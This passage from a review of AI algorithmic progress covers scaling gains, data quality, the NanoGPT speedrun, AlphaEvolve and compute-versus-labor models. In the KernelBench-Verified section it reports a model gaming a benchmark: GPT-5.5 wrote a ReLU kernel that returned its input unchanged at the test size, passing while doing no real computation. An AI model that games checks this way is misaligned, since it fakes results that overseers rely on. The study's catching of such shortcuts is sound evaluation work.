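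If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, in 2019. But both are the same basic kind of network, and Ho doubted that the design changes between them could explain so large a gap. The review considers two other explanations. A few improvements may have become more valuable as training runs grew, and the data may have improved more than the algorithms.

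### Improvements that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen.

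Before 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time and keep a running summary. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which can use every earlier token directly. Nearly all of today's large models are transformers with later refinements.

Most of the refinements saved little compute. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a better way of encoding the order of words made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function (the formula a network applies between its layers) made it 1.17 times as efficient. Newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, improved efficiency by less than 5 percent. The largest gain from a single refinement was 1.87-fold.

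Together, the refinements gained even less than these figures suggest. Multiplying the separate gains of four refinements gives 3.43-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues removed all four at once, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers therefore overestimates progress. Even after including published estimates for methods they did not test, such as about twofold for mixtures of experts, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

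The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different, because its benefit grew with the amount of compute.

| Training compute of the transformer | Gain over an LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3× | Measured |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26× | Measured |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP | about 21,400× | Extrapolated; includes 2× for mixture of experts |

For both networks, loss falls toward a floor of about 1.9 as compute grows. The gap above that floor scales as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer's loss, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, grows as its compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Going from 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP is 8.3 such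 increases, which raise the advantage from 6.3-fold to roughly 10,000-fold. The factor of two for mixture of experts brings the total close to the figure in the table.

The second scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide training compute between model size and text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Given ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that the two should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. The old rule wasted little compute at the scale OpenAI had tested, but the waste grew as models got larger. Gundlach and colleagues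 calculate that at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the new rule reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold.

Together the two changes account for a factor of about 8,500 of the 21,400-fold gain, or 91 percent on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of about 2.5.

The large numbers depend on both curves keeping their shape far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the largest LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match the transformer in the last row, ten orders of magnitude more than the group used to train any LSTM. The numbers also depend on the assumption that more careful tuning could not have made LSTMs scale better, although researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. Earlier studies give conflicting results on whether LSTMs and transformers scale differently.

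Gundlach and colleagues tested how their estimate of the total gain by 2023 changes when the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger. The estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their central estimate was 3,360-fold in this analysis and 6,930-fold elsewhere in the paper. The measured rise from 6.3-fold to 26-fold is good evidence that the advantage grows with scale, but the size of the gain at the frontier is uncertain by a factor of 70 or more.

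Scale dependence also affects how to interpret an annual rate of algorithmic progress. If developers train ever-larger transformers without changing the method, efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens as compute grows, but it does not grow at all relative to an earlier transformer. This part of measured progress would stop if training runs stopped growing, even if researchers were as inventive as before.

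### Better training data

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Beren attributes the difference to training data, since Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 also saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions resembling those in benchmarks. AI companies were also spending heavily on data, and two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year. Beren offered the claim as a judgment from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

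Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a larger version of that test. It combined seven public model recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two savings would give. As with the refinements Gundlach and colleagues tested, the separate gains overlap.

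The advantage of better data may be smaller for frontier models. A small model can store little, so it benefits from having useless text removed before training. A large model can store almost all of the text, and strict filtering can leave it with too little to train on. Small experiments also understate the gains from better training recipes. Much of the research on model design made it possible to train on thousands of chips without instability or running out of memory, problems that hardly arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

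Some of the data gain came from using text better. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach compares GPT-2's original training with later copies by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI probably showed GPT-2 the same text about ten times, for roughly 100 billion tokens in total. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered text, each seen once. Gundlach suspects that the quality of the text accounts for a factor of two to four, and that the rest came from having more text, avoiding repetition, and matching the amount of text to the size of the model.

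Gains from data depend less on growing compute, so they could continue for a while during a hardware slowdown. Ho also thinks data better explains why models improved over the past year even though training compute grew little. But most of the public datasets in the 2019–2025 experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only up to a point. After that, developers need new text, which experts must write or other models must generate. Generating text uses compute that the usual estimates leave out, because they count only the final model's compute.

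### Differences between developers

If methods spread slowly, some developers should be able to train much better models than others with the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

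The regression explains a model's score by its compute, release period and developer, and attributes the remainder to the model. It uses the log-odds of the score p, ln(p/(1 − p)). A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. At equal compute, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last of the three periods than for models from the first. This shared progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The middles of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year.

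| What Mertens and colleagues compared | Factor in compute |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the best model, first period to last | about 5,000× |
| Shared algorithmic progress | 7.5× |
| Most efficient developer (Microsoft) against small developers | 61× |
| Models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after removing developer and period effects | 41× |
| Fall in compute for a modest score, major developers | 50× |
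| The same, including small developers | about 8,000× |

At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and growth in compute alone could account for the whole rise in the best score. Better methods mattered more for small models. For example, Nvidia needed about a fiftieth of the compute that Google had used earlier to reach the same modest score.

The factor of 61 overstates the slack, meaning the compute that small developers could save by copying Microsoft. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from synthetic text, and the compute total does not include the larger models that wrote it. Developers also build models for different purposes. Most of the 809 models are adapted versions of a few hundred base models, and a model adapted for conversation looks inefficient on an academic test. On a mathematics test, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles widens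 from 41-fold to 186-fold.

The ranking of developers also fits poorly with other evidence. The study gives DeepSeek a factor of 2.3 over small developers, and its coefficient for Meta implies about 4.8, although DeepSeek trained V3 with a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1. The study averages all of a company's models over more than two years, and the error margins are too wide to separate the two companies. The conversion into compute is also sensitive to the choice of models. The estimate of shared progress rises from 7.5-fold to about 51-fold when only the larger models of major developers are included, and falls to 1.7-fold when only their smaller models are.

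A company also cannot use a method that a rival keeps secret until it hires someone who knows the method, reads about it or reinvents it. Secrecy does not explain the 41-fold range between models from the same developer, which Mertens and colleagues think could mean that there is still much room for improvement. But the range also reflects differences in the models' purposes and errors in the compute figures, so it is better treated as an upper limit on slack than as an estimate.

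### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest gives a cleaner record of progress because the hardware, data and goal stay the same. Karpathy had written a program that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) invited anyone to reach the same loss, 3.28 on a public collection of web text, in less time. Contestants may change almost anything except the text and must publish their code.

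Jordan's log covers the records up to early 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers later records, up to about October 2025, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed all 77 records up to March 2026. A later entrant describes a May 2026 record in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). In June, Backlist (2026), a link-collecting site, listed an announcement that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record time again.

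| Date | Time | Speedup since the start | Notable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1× | Karpathy's program |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8× | Muon, a new way to update parameters |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.0 min | 9× | New software for attention, the step in which tokens look back at earlier ones |
| January 26, 2025 | 2.9 min | 15× | Smaller batches of text |
| About October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 19× | Many small changes |
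| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 31× | Many small changes |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | 33× | A new control on attention, which allowed fewer training steps |
| June 2026 | 77.3 s | 35× | Found with Recursive's AI system |

Most of the early gain came from learning more from each token. By early 2025, the winning program trained on 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a nearly 14-fold reduction, while training time had fallen 15-fold. Gundlach estimates that, over the whole contest, improvements other than reduced arithmetic, such as keeping the chips busier, sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1. Karpathy's program already used fast software, so little of that kind of slack remained.

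METR sorted the records by the origin of their ideas, with help from an AI coding assistant. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, ideas they substantially adapted 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, invention produced about 14 percent of the gain and direct imports more than half. The November 2024 record, for instance, came mainly from switching to a software tool that others had just released.

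As the easy savings ran out, inventions became more common, accounting for only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones. Progress also slowed, from a 15-fold gain in the first eight months to about a twofold gain in the next 14, which included several months in 2025 when the record barely moved. Removing slack should produce this pattern. The count includes only successful ideas, so it cannot show how much harder the later ones were to find.

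The same record supports very different annual rates. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. But Karpathy's program followed a design from 2019, so the contestants were also applying several years of published research. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year, almost exactly the rate that the MIT experiments imply for small models. Similarly, a company that starts far behind the best known methods can appear to innovate very quickly for a year or two while it catches up.

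Small models may not predict what works in large ones. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks probably will not scale, such as limiting how confident the model's predictions can become. When the contest's program was about 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's, Jordan enlarged its model to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much, so most of the gain remained after a 12-fold increase in size. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used Muon to train models thousands of times larger than the contest's original one.

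Improvements from the speedrun have also made small models cheaper to train outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, whereas in January 2026 a newer program with many of those improvements beat its score for $73. Gundlach estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for about a factor of ten of this 600-fold fall over seven years, which leaves about 60-fold, or 1.8-fold a year, for better software and data.

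The contest fixes the hardware for each run but does not limit how many runs people make while looking for an improvement. A record run now takes about ten minutes of GPU time in total, so contestants can test many ideas that fail. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours on a separate track for parameter-update methods to reduce the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2 percent.

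## AI systems that search for efficiency gains

Prime Intellect used AI agents to cut its training step count by 2 percent over 10,000 runs, which a team of people could hardly have planned. The agents repeatedly changed the program, measured the result, and kept the change if it helped. Companies now use the same method to tune data centers, chips and GPU programs. If savings went untaken mainly because engineers' time was expensive, this method should capture them quickly.

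### The search loop

An engineer supplies a working program and an evaluator, a script that runs any version of the program, checks its output and returns a score such as its running time. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, which Google DeepMind built on Gemini models.

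*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve searches for faster programs. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs, gives some of them to a Gemini model along with instructions, and compiles and scores the programs the model writes. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. The system also keeps the programs varied, for instance by evolving several separate populations, because a slower program may contain an idea that later leads to a faster one.

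Efficiency work suits this loop because a computer can check that a new version of a function returns the same answers as the old one and measure whether it runs faster. A new feature needs a person to judge whether it is any good.

When a system times many programs automatically, measurement error can make some of them look faster than they are. Suppose it times 1,000 programs that are all exactly as fast as the original, and the random error in each timing has a standard deviation of 1 percent. The best of them will appear about 3 percent faster than the original. The evaluator therefore has to time the winners again to confirm a small gain.

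### AlphaEvolve inside and outside Google

Google's scheduling system, Borg, decides which machine runs each job. A poor choice can fill a machine's memory while most of its processors sit idle, so no other job fits. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule that scores how well each machine suits a job. The company's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, equivalent to 7,000 machines for every million.

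AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that it beat strategies designed by human experts. The kernel, the small program that performs this operation, ran 23 percent faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. Making a step 1.23 times as fast removes 19 percent of its time, so these figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 percent of training time, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. When the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of progress, though it would still save $1 million on a $100 million training run.

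Google began selling access to AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. The three customers' results in the table come from Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026), and Google's own come from Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement.

| User | Gain | Baseline | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.7% of computing resources | Earlier scheduling | In production |
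| Google | Gemini training 1% shorter | Kernel tuned by experts | In use for training |
| Google | Attention kernel up to 32.5% faster | FlashAttention, a heavily tuned program | Use in production not reported |
| JetBrains, programming tools | 15 to 20% faster | Existing product | Engineers decide what to release |
| Klarna, payments | Training speed doubled | Its own training program | Use in production not reported |
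| Kinaxis, supply-chain software | Running time cut by over 90% | Its own mature algorithms | Early tests on benchmark data |

Slack could explain this pattern. Google, which had tuned its code for years, gained about one percent in total, while some companies with fewer specialists improved a single program by a factor of two or ten. Klarna's search took three weeks and tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs. But Google chose which customers to feature and does not report how many searches failed, so these gains are not typical.

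A second company report, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), adds that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its TPU chips. In two days, the system found better rules for choosing what to discard from a full cache, work that had previously taken people months. It also helped reduce the storage software takes up by nearly 9 percent. That figure probably refers to the inlining rule by Chen and colleagues, which barely improved on Google's earlier neural network.

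Some of AlphaEvolve's results are new, but more often it has matched what people already knew. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices in 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Applied recursively at all six levels of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix multiplication, this would save about 12 percent of the multiplications, before counting any extra additions. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent.

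### GPU kernels written by language models

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write fast GPU kernels. Its 250 tasks range from single operations to whole neural networks, and each kernel is compared with PyTorch, the software library in which most developers build AI models. A kernel succeeds only if it gives the right answer and beats PyTorch's time by a chosen factor. *AutoSci* (2026) reports that in the first results, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks, but that ten rounds of feedback raised the success rate of DeepSeek's R1 model from 36 to 72 percent on tasks that chain several operations together.

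*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran at only 0.88 times PyTorch's speed when measured with a fair baseline and stricter checks. The other six models tested did worse. In the standard test, GPT-5.5's kernels had run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average, so models appeared to have overtaken it.

Most of the difference came from one line of code that turns on a PyTorch setting called TF32. Without it, PyTorch does not use the special matrix multiplication units in Nvidia's GPUs on ordinary 32-bit numbers. The setting gives up a little precision but can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. A model could therefore seem to achieve a large speedup by calling Nvidia's own library with the setting on. A developer who has not turned it on does have slack, but can remove it with that one line and does not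 need a new kernel.

Some kernels also passed the standard test without doing the required computation. The test uses only inputs between 0 and 1. One task, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it was the size used in the test. This kernel passed and ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues caught such shortcuts by also testing each kernel on inputs they had tripled, divided by 100 or made negative.

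A loose accuracy limit can also let a kernel score higher by using less accurate arithmetic. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports cutting the allowed error in another search system from one part in 100 to one in 10,000 to match the needs of production software.

The 0.88 figure understates what the full search loop could do. Each model made five independent attempts at each task, with no feedback between them. The average also includes slow kernels that a user would discard. If one kernel runs at twice PyTorch's speed and another at 0.4 times, their geometric mean is 0.89, but a user who keeps the fast kernel and uses PyTorch for the other task gets 1.41. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53 percent of the tasks, so selecting kernels this way would have produced an overall speedup.

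Models also did well with a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the special units automatically. GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on the chained tasks, mainly because they fused several operations into one and avoided storing intermediate results. PyTorch has an optional compiler that also fuses operations. Zhang and colleagues did not use it as a baseline, and they expect the models would look worse against it. Fusing can also increase memory use, and 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch did.

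### AI entries in training contests

METR treats cases such as AlphaEvolve's faster kernels as anecdotes and considers public contests especially useful evidence, because they let researchers compare agents with human progress over time. In a July report on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon. METR plots the improvement that people and agents each achieve against the money they spend. Agents achieve more at small budgets, and the horizon is the budget at which people overtake them.

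Each further 1 percent speedup now takes about $2,500 of human labor. The 31-fold speedup reached by March 2026 equals 345 successive gains of 1 percent, which would have cost about $860,000 at that price. METR estimates the total human effort at only $250,000, according to the technology site The Decoder, or about $700 per 1 percent gain on average. The latest gains therefore cost more than three times the average, which fits the slowdown in the contest's records.

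METR tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not the newest ones. The agents' horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, about what it would cost to get a 1 percent gain from human labor. At METR's price, the 5 percent gain that Recursive's AI system made in June 2026 would have taken about $12,500 of human labor, well above those horizons. But Recursive could choose which results to announce, and the contest does not record what the search cost.

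Much more of this work happens inside the leading laboratories. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites September 2026 reports by Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that AI is automating a large amount of research there. The size of any speedup a laboratory measures on its own training code depends on how efficient that code already was. A model could speed up the plain Python matrix program by a factor of more than 60,000 by applying published methods, but the same model might gain only 2 percent on the speedrun's record program.

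### Choosing experiments

TasteVal measures how well a model chooses experiments. One model acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. A second, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The researcher gets 40 hours of chip time for each of eight tasks, such as selecting training text or training a small language model. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 human experts, who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia, to do the researcher's job under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

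A model's score is the compute the best expert needed to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the model needed, so a model that needs half as much compute scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

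The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' best, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not speed up. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner than earlier ones did, but their ability to surpass it has not improved as quickly.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final submissions by the origin of their ideas. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined several known methods, a few modified a known method, and none invented a new one. Among the human submissions, 20 percent tuned, 72 percent combined and 8 percent modified. The experts did not invent a new method either, so the result does not show that models are worse at invention than people. A task with 40 hours on one chip may be too small to reward invention.

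Opus 5.5's lead also depends on having a clear goal. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models, since it is often unknown in real research. Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the efficiency of the experts, who had seen the scoring method. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. Models were also careless about noise. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any smaller gain, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

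### What cheap search does to slack

The fall in cost matters more for slack than the ratio of 2.3. As long as hardware costs halve every two years, a company should pay at most about 2.2 years of savings for a project. An attempt that costs $9,123 is therefore worthwhile only if it saves more than about $4,100 a year, while one that costs $282 needs to save only about $130 a year. Companies that rationally ignored small savings now have a reason to pursue them.

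This does not mean that they will collect 30 times as much. Suppose a company could make one saving worth $1 million a year, ten worth at least $100,000, a hundred worth at least $10,000, and so on. Savings between $10,000 and $100,000 would then total about $2.3 million a year, as would those between $1,000 and $10,000. Each tenfold fall in the cost of search would therefore bring a one-time increase of about $2.3 million in annual savings.

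After that, agents can keep slack low by finding new waste within weeks, as Meta's agents do with regressions. A company that already works this way has less slack left to recover when chips become scarce, so cheap search may use up the slack before a hardware slowdown.

Risk is harder to remove. JetBrains' director of engineering says of AlphaEvolve that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." If a proposed change costs $5 to generate and takes a $100-an-hour engineer two hours to check, the total is $205. A tenfold fall in the cost of generating it would save only $4.50. Where a computer can verify the change, the total can keep falling. For example, Google checked that AlphaEvolve's new TPU circuit still gave correct results before adding it to the design.

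Automated search also does nothing about waste that suits the people responsible for it. A desktop software company gains little from using less of its customers' memory, even if an agent does the work for free. Lack of a better algorithm was not why the university researchers reserved GPUs for far longer than they needed, or why the iron miners waited for the right repair worker. Most companies in VentureBeat's survey left GPUs idle even though capable coding agents were already on sale. Much of that waste probably comes from reservations and panic buying, which no evaluator measures.

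Pressure may also affect AI search less than it affects human tuning. When chip prices double, an engineer's wages stay the same, but the compute they save is worth twice as much. The cost of a search that runs on chips doubles along with the saving, so whether it saves money depends on the size of the workload, not the chip price. Prime Intellect's search took 14,000 GPU-hours. If a search of that size cut 1 percent from a training run like DeepSeek-V3's, it would save 28,000 GPU-hours, twice what it used. The same cut to a training run of 100,000 GPU-hours would save 1,000, so the search would lose money at any chip price.

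## Whether research effort can replace computing power

AI agents are making research labor cheaper, and a hardware slowdown would make computing power scarcer. If labs could make up for missing chips by having more people and agents work on algorithms, a slowdown would do little harm to AI progress. Researchers disagree about whether they could. They disagree about how much compute labs need to discover better algorithms, and about how much labs need before those algorithms provide a benefit.

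### Two expectations

People who expect progress to hold up point out that researchers often find good ideas through small experiments. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online essay, argues that algorithms research uses a lot of compute across many small runs, so halting only the largest training runs would barely slow it. Tom Davidson makes the fullest case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks a lab with abundant labor and fixed compute could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and tune every part of its software.

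Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that directed technical change may have led labs to algorithms that work best at large scale, because the labs expected to have ever more compute. Labs that expected their compute to stop growing might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

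Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI research needs experiments and data as well as thought, so multiplying the thought alone would soon achieve little. He also thinks that most important innovations take compute to discover and work only at large scale. The MIT experiments support the point about scale, since the advantage of transformers over older networks grew with compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a similar view into its forecast by tying algorithmic progress to compute growth.

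Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of the scale argument as a formula, in which a model's capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 changes nothing, because the lab lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Raising both to 20 quadruples capability. In this world, research effort cannot replace compute at all, however clever the researchers are.

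Few studies have directly tested whether research effort can replace computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examines whether language models would keep improving if computing power were frozen, and separates advances that depend on compute from those that do not. A critic of Henry Josephson's essay on the same issue, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, objected that the experiments covered only one compute-dependent method, but agreed that less compute would substantially slow research on algorithms.

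### A formula for research speed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labor, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labor, and Forethought weights them equally by setting it to 0.5. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and each input limits what the other can achieve.

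An Epoch AI post suggested ρ = −0.4, based on a 2014 estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so unlimited labor at today's compute could speed up research by a factor of at most 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

If compute halves, the compute term K^ρ rises to 0.5^−0.4 = 1.32. The two terms must average 1 to keep research at its present speed, so the labor term L^ρ has to fall to 0.68, which takes about 2.6 times as much labor. If compute falls to 18 percent of today's level, K^ρ reaches 2 and the labor term would have to be zero, so below that level no amount of labor can maintain the present speed.

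| ρ | σ | Top speed with unlimited labor | Labor needed to offset halved compute | Compute below which labor cannot compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | No amount is enough | 50% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7× | 2.6× | 18% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 2.2× | 3% |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | 2× | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | No limit | 1.7× | None |

When labor and compute substitute more freely, the limits disappear. At ρ = 0, a lab with a tenth of the compute could keep its pace with ten times the labor. At ρ = 0.5, four times the labor would make up for having no compute, which is absurd in a field whose experiments consist of training neural networks. High values of σ can therefore hold only within a limited range.

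These results also depend on the assumption that compute and labor have equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, with ρ still at −0.4, unlimited labor makes research at most 2.8 times as fast, and offsetting a halving of compute takes about 13 times the labor.

A hardware slowdown would more likely stop compute from growing than halve it. Constant compute would still matter because ideas get harder to find, so labs need more research effort each year to keep progressing at the same rate. Suppose effort has to double every year while compute stays constant. With ρ = −0.4, labor would have to grow about fivefold in the first year and reach almost 120 times its original level by the end of the second. After two and a half years, no amount of labor would be enough. With ρ = −0.2, that point comes after five years. With ρ = 0, more labor can always make up for the constant compute,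 but it has to quadruple every year.

### Estimates from company spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research from what companies bought. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies could easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have bought far more compute per researcher.

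One study collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When researchers' pay rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher rose by about 2.58 percent. This ratio is the elasticity of substitution (σ), and a value this high suggests that compute and labor are easy to substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A company that trains models ten times as large needs ten times as much compute for an experiment of the same relative size. By this measure, the cost of experiments near the frontier rose faster than the cost of researchers. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

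The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute equaled a third of its training compute in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends entirely on prices and staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, although the two figures may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu also filled in many salaries from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay.

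If training runs also stopped growing in a slowdown, the computing power needed for a near-frontier experiment would stop rising. Labs could then run as many of these experiments as before, so even under the pessimistic estimate, progress would slow gradually as ideas became harder to find.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, cataloged 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each, Barnett estimated the total arithmetic in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware the researchers had.

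| Innovation | What it does | Arithmetic in the experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Lets a model use every earlier token directly | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Simplifies a step that keeps a network's numbers in a workable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory needs over many GPUs | Negligible | 50,000 |
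| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with fewer memory accesses | 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2,540 |

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have made under a legal cap on compute. Capping total arithmetic at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100 chips, which together do roughly 8,000 trillion operations per second. The two caps would have blocked different innovations. ZeRO, for example, needed almost no arithmetic to test but far more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations used negligible arithmetic, usually because they gave the same mathematical result as an older method and needed only a speed test.

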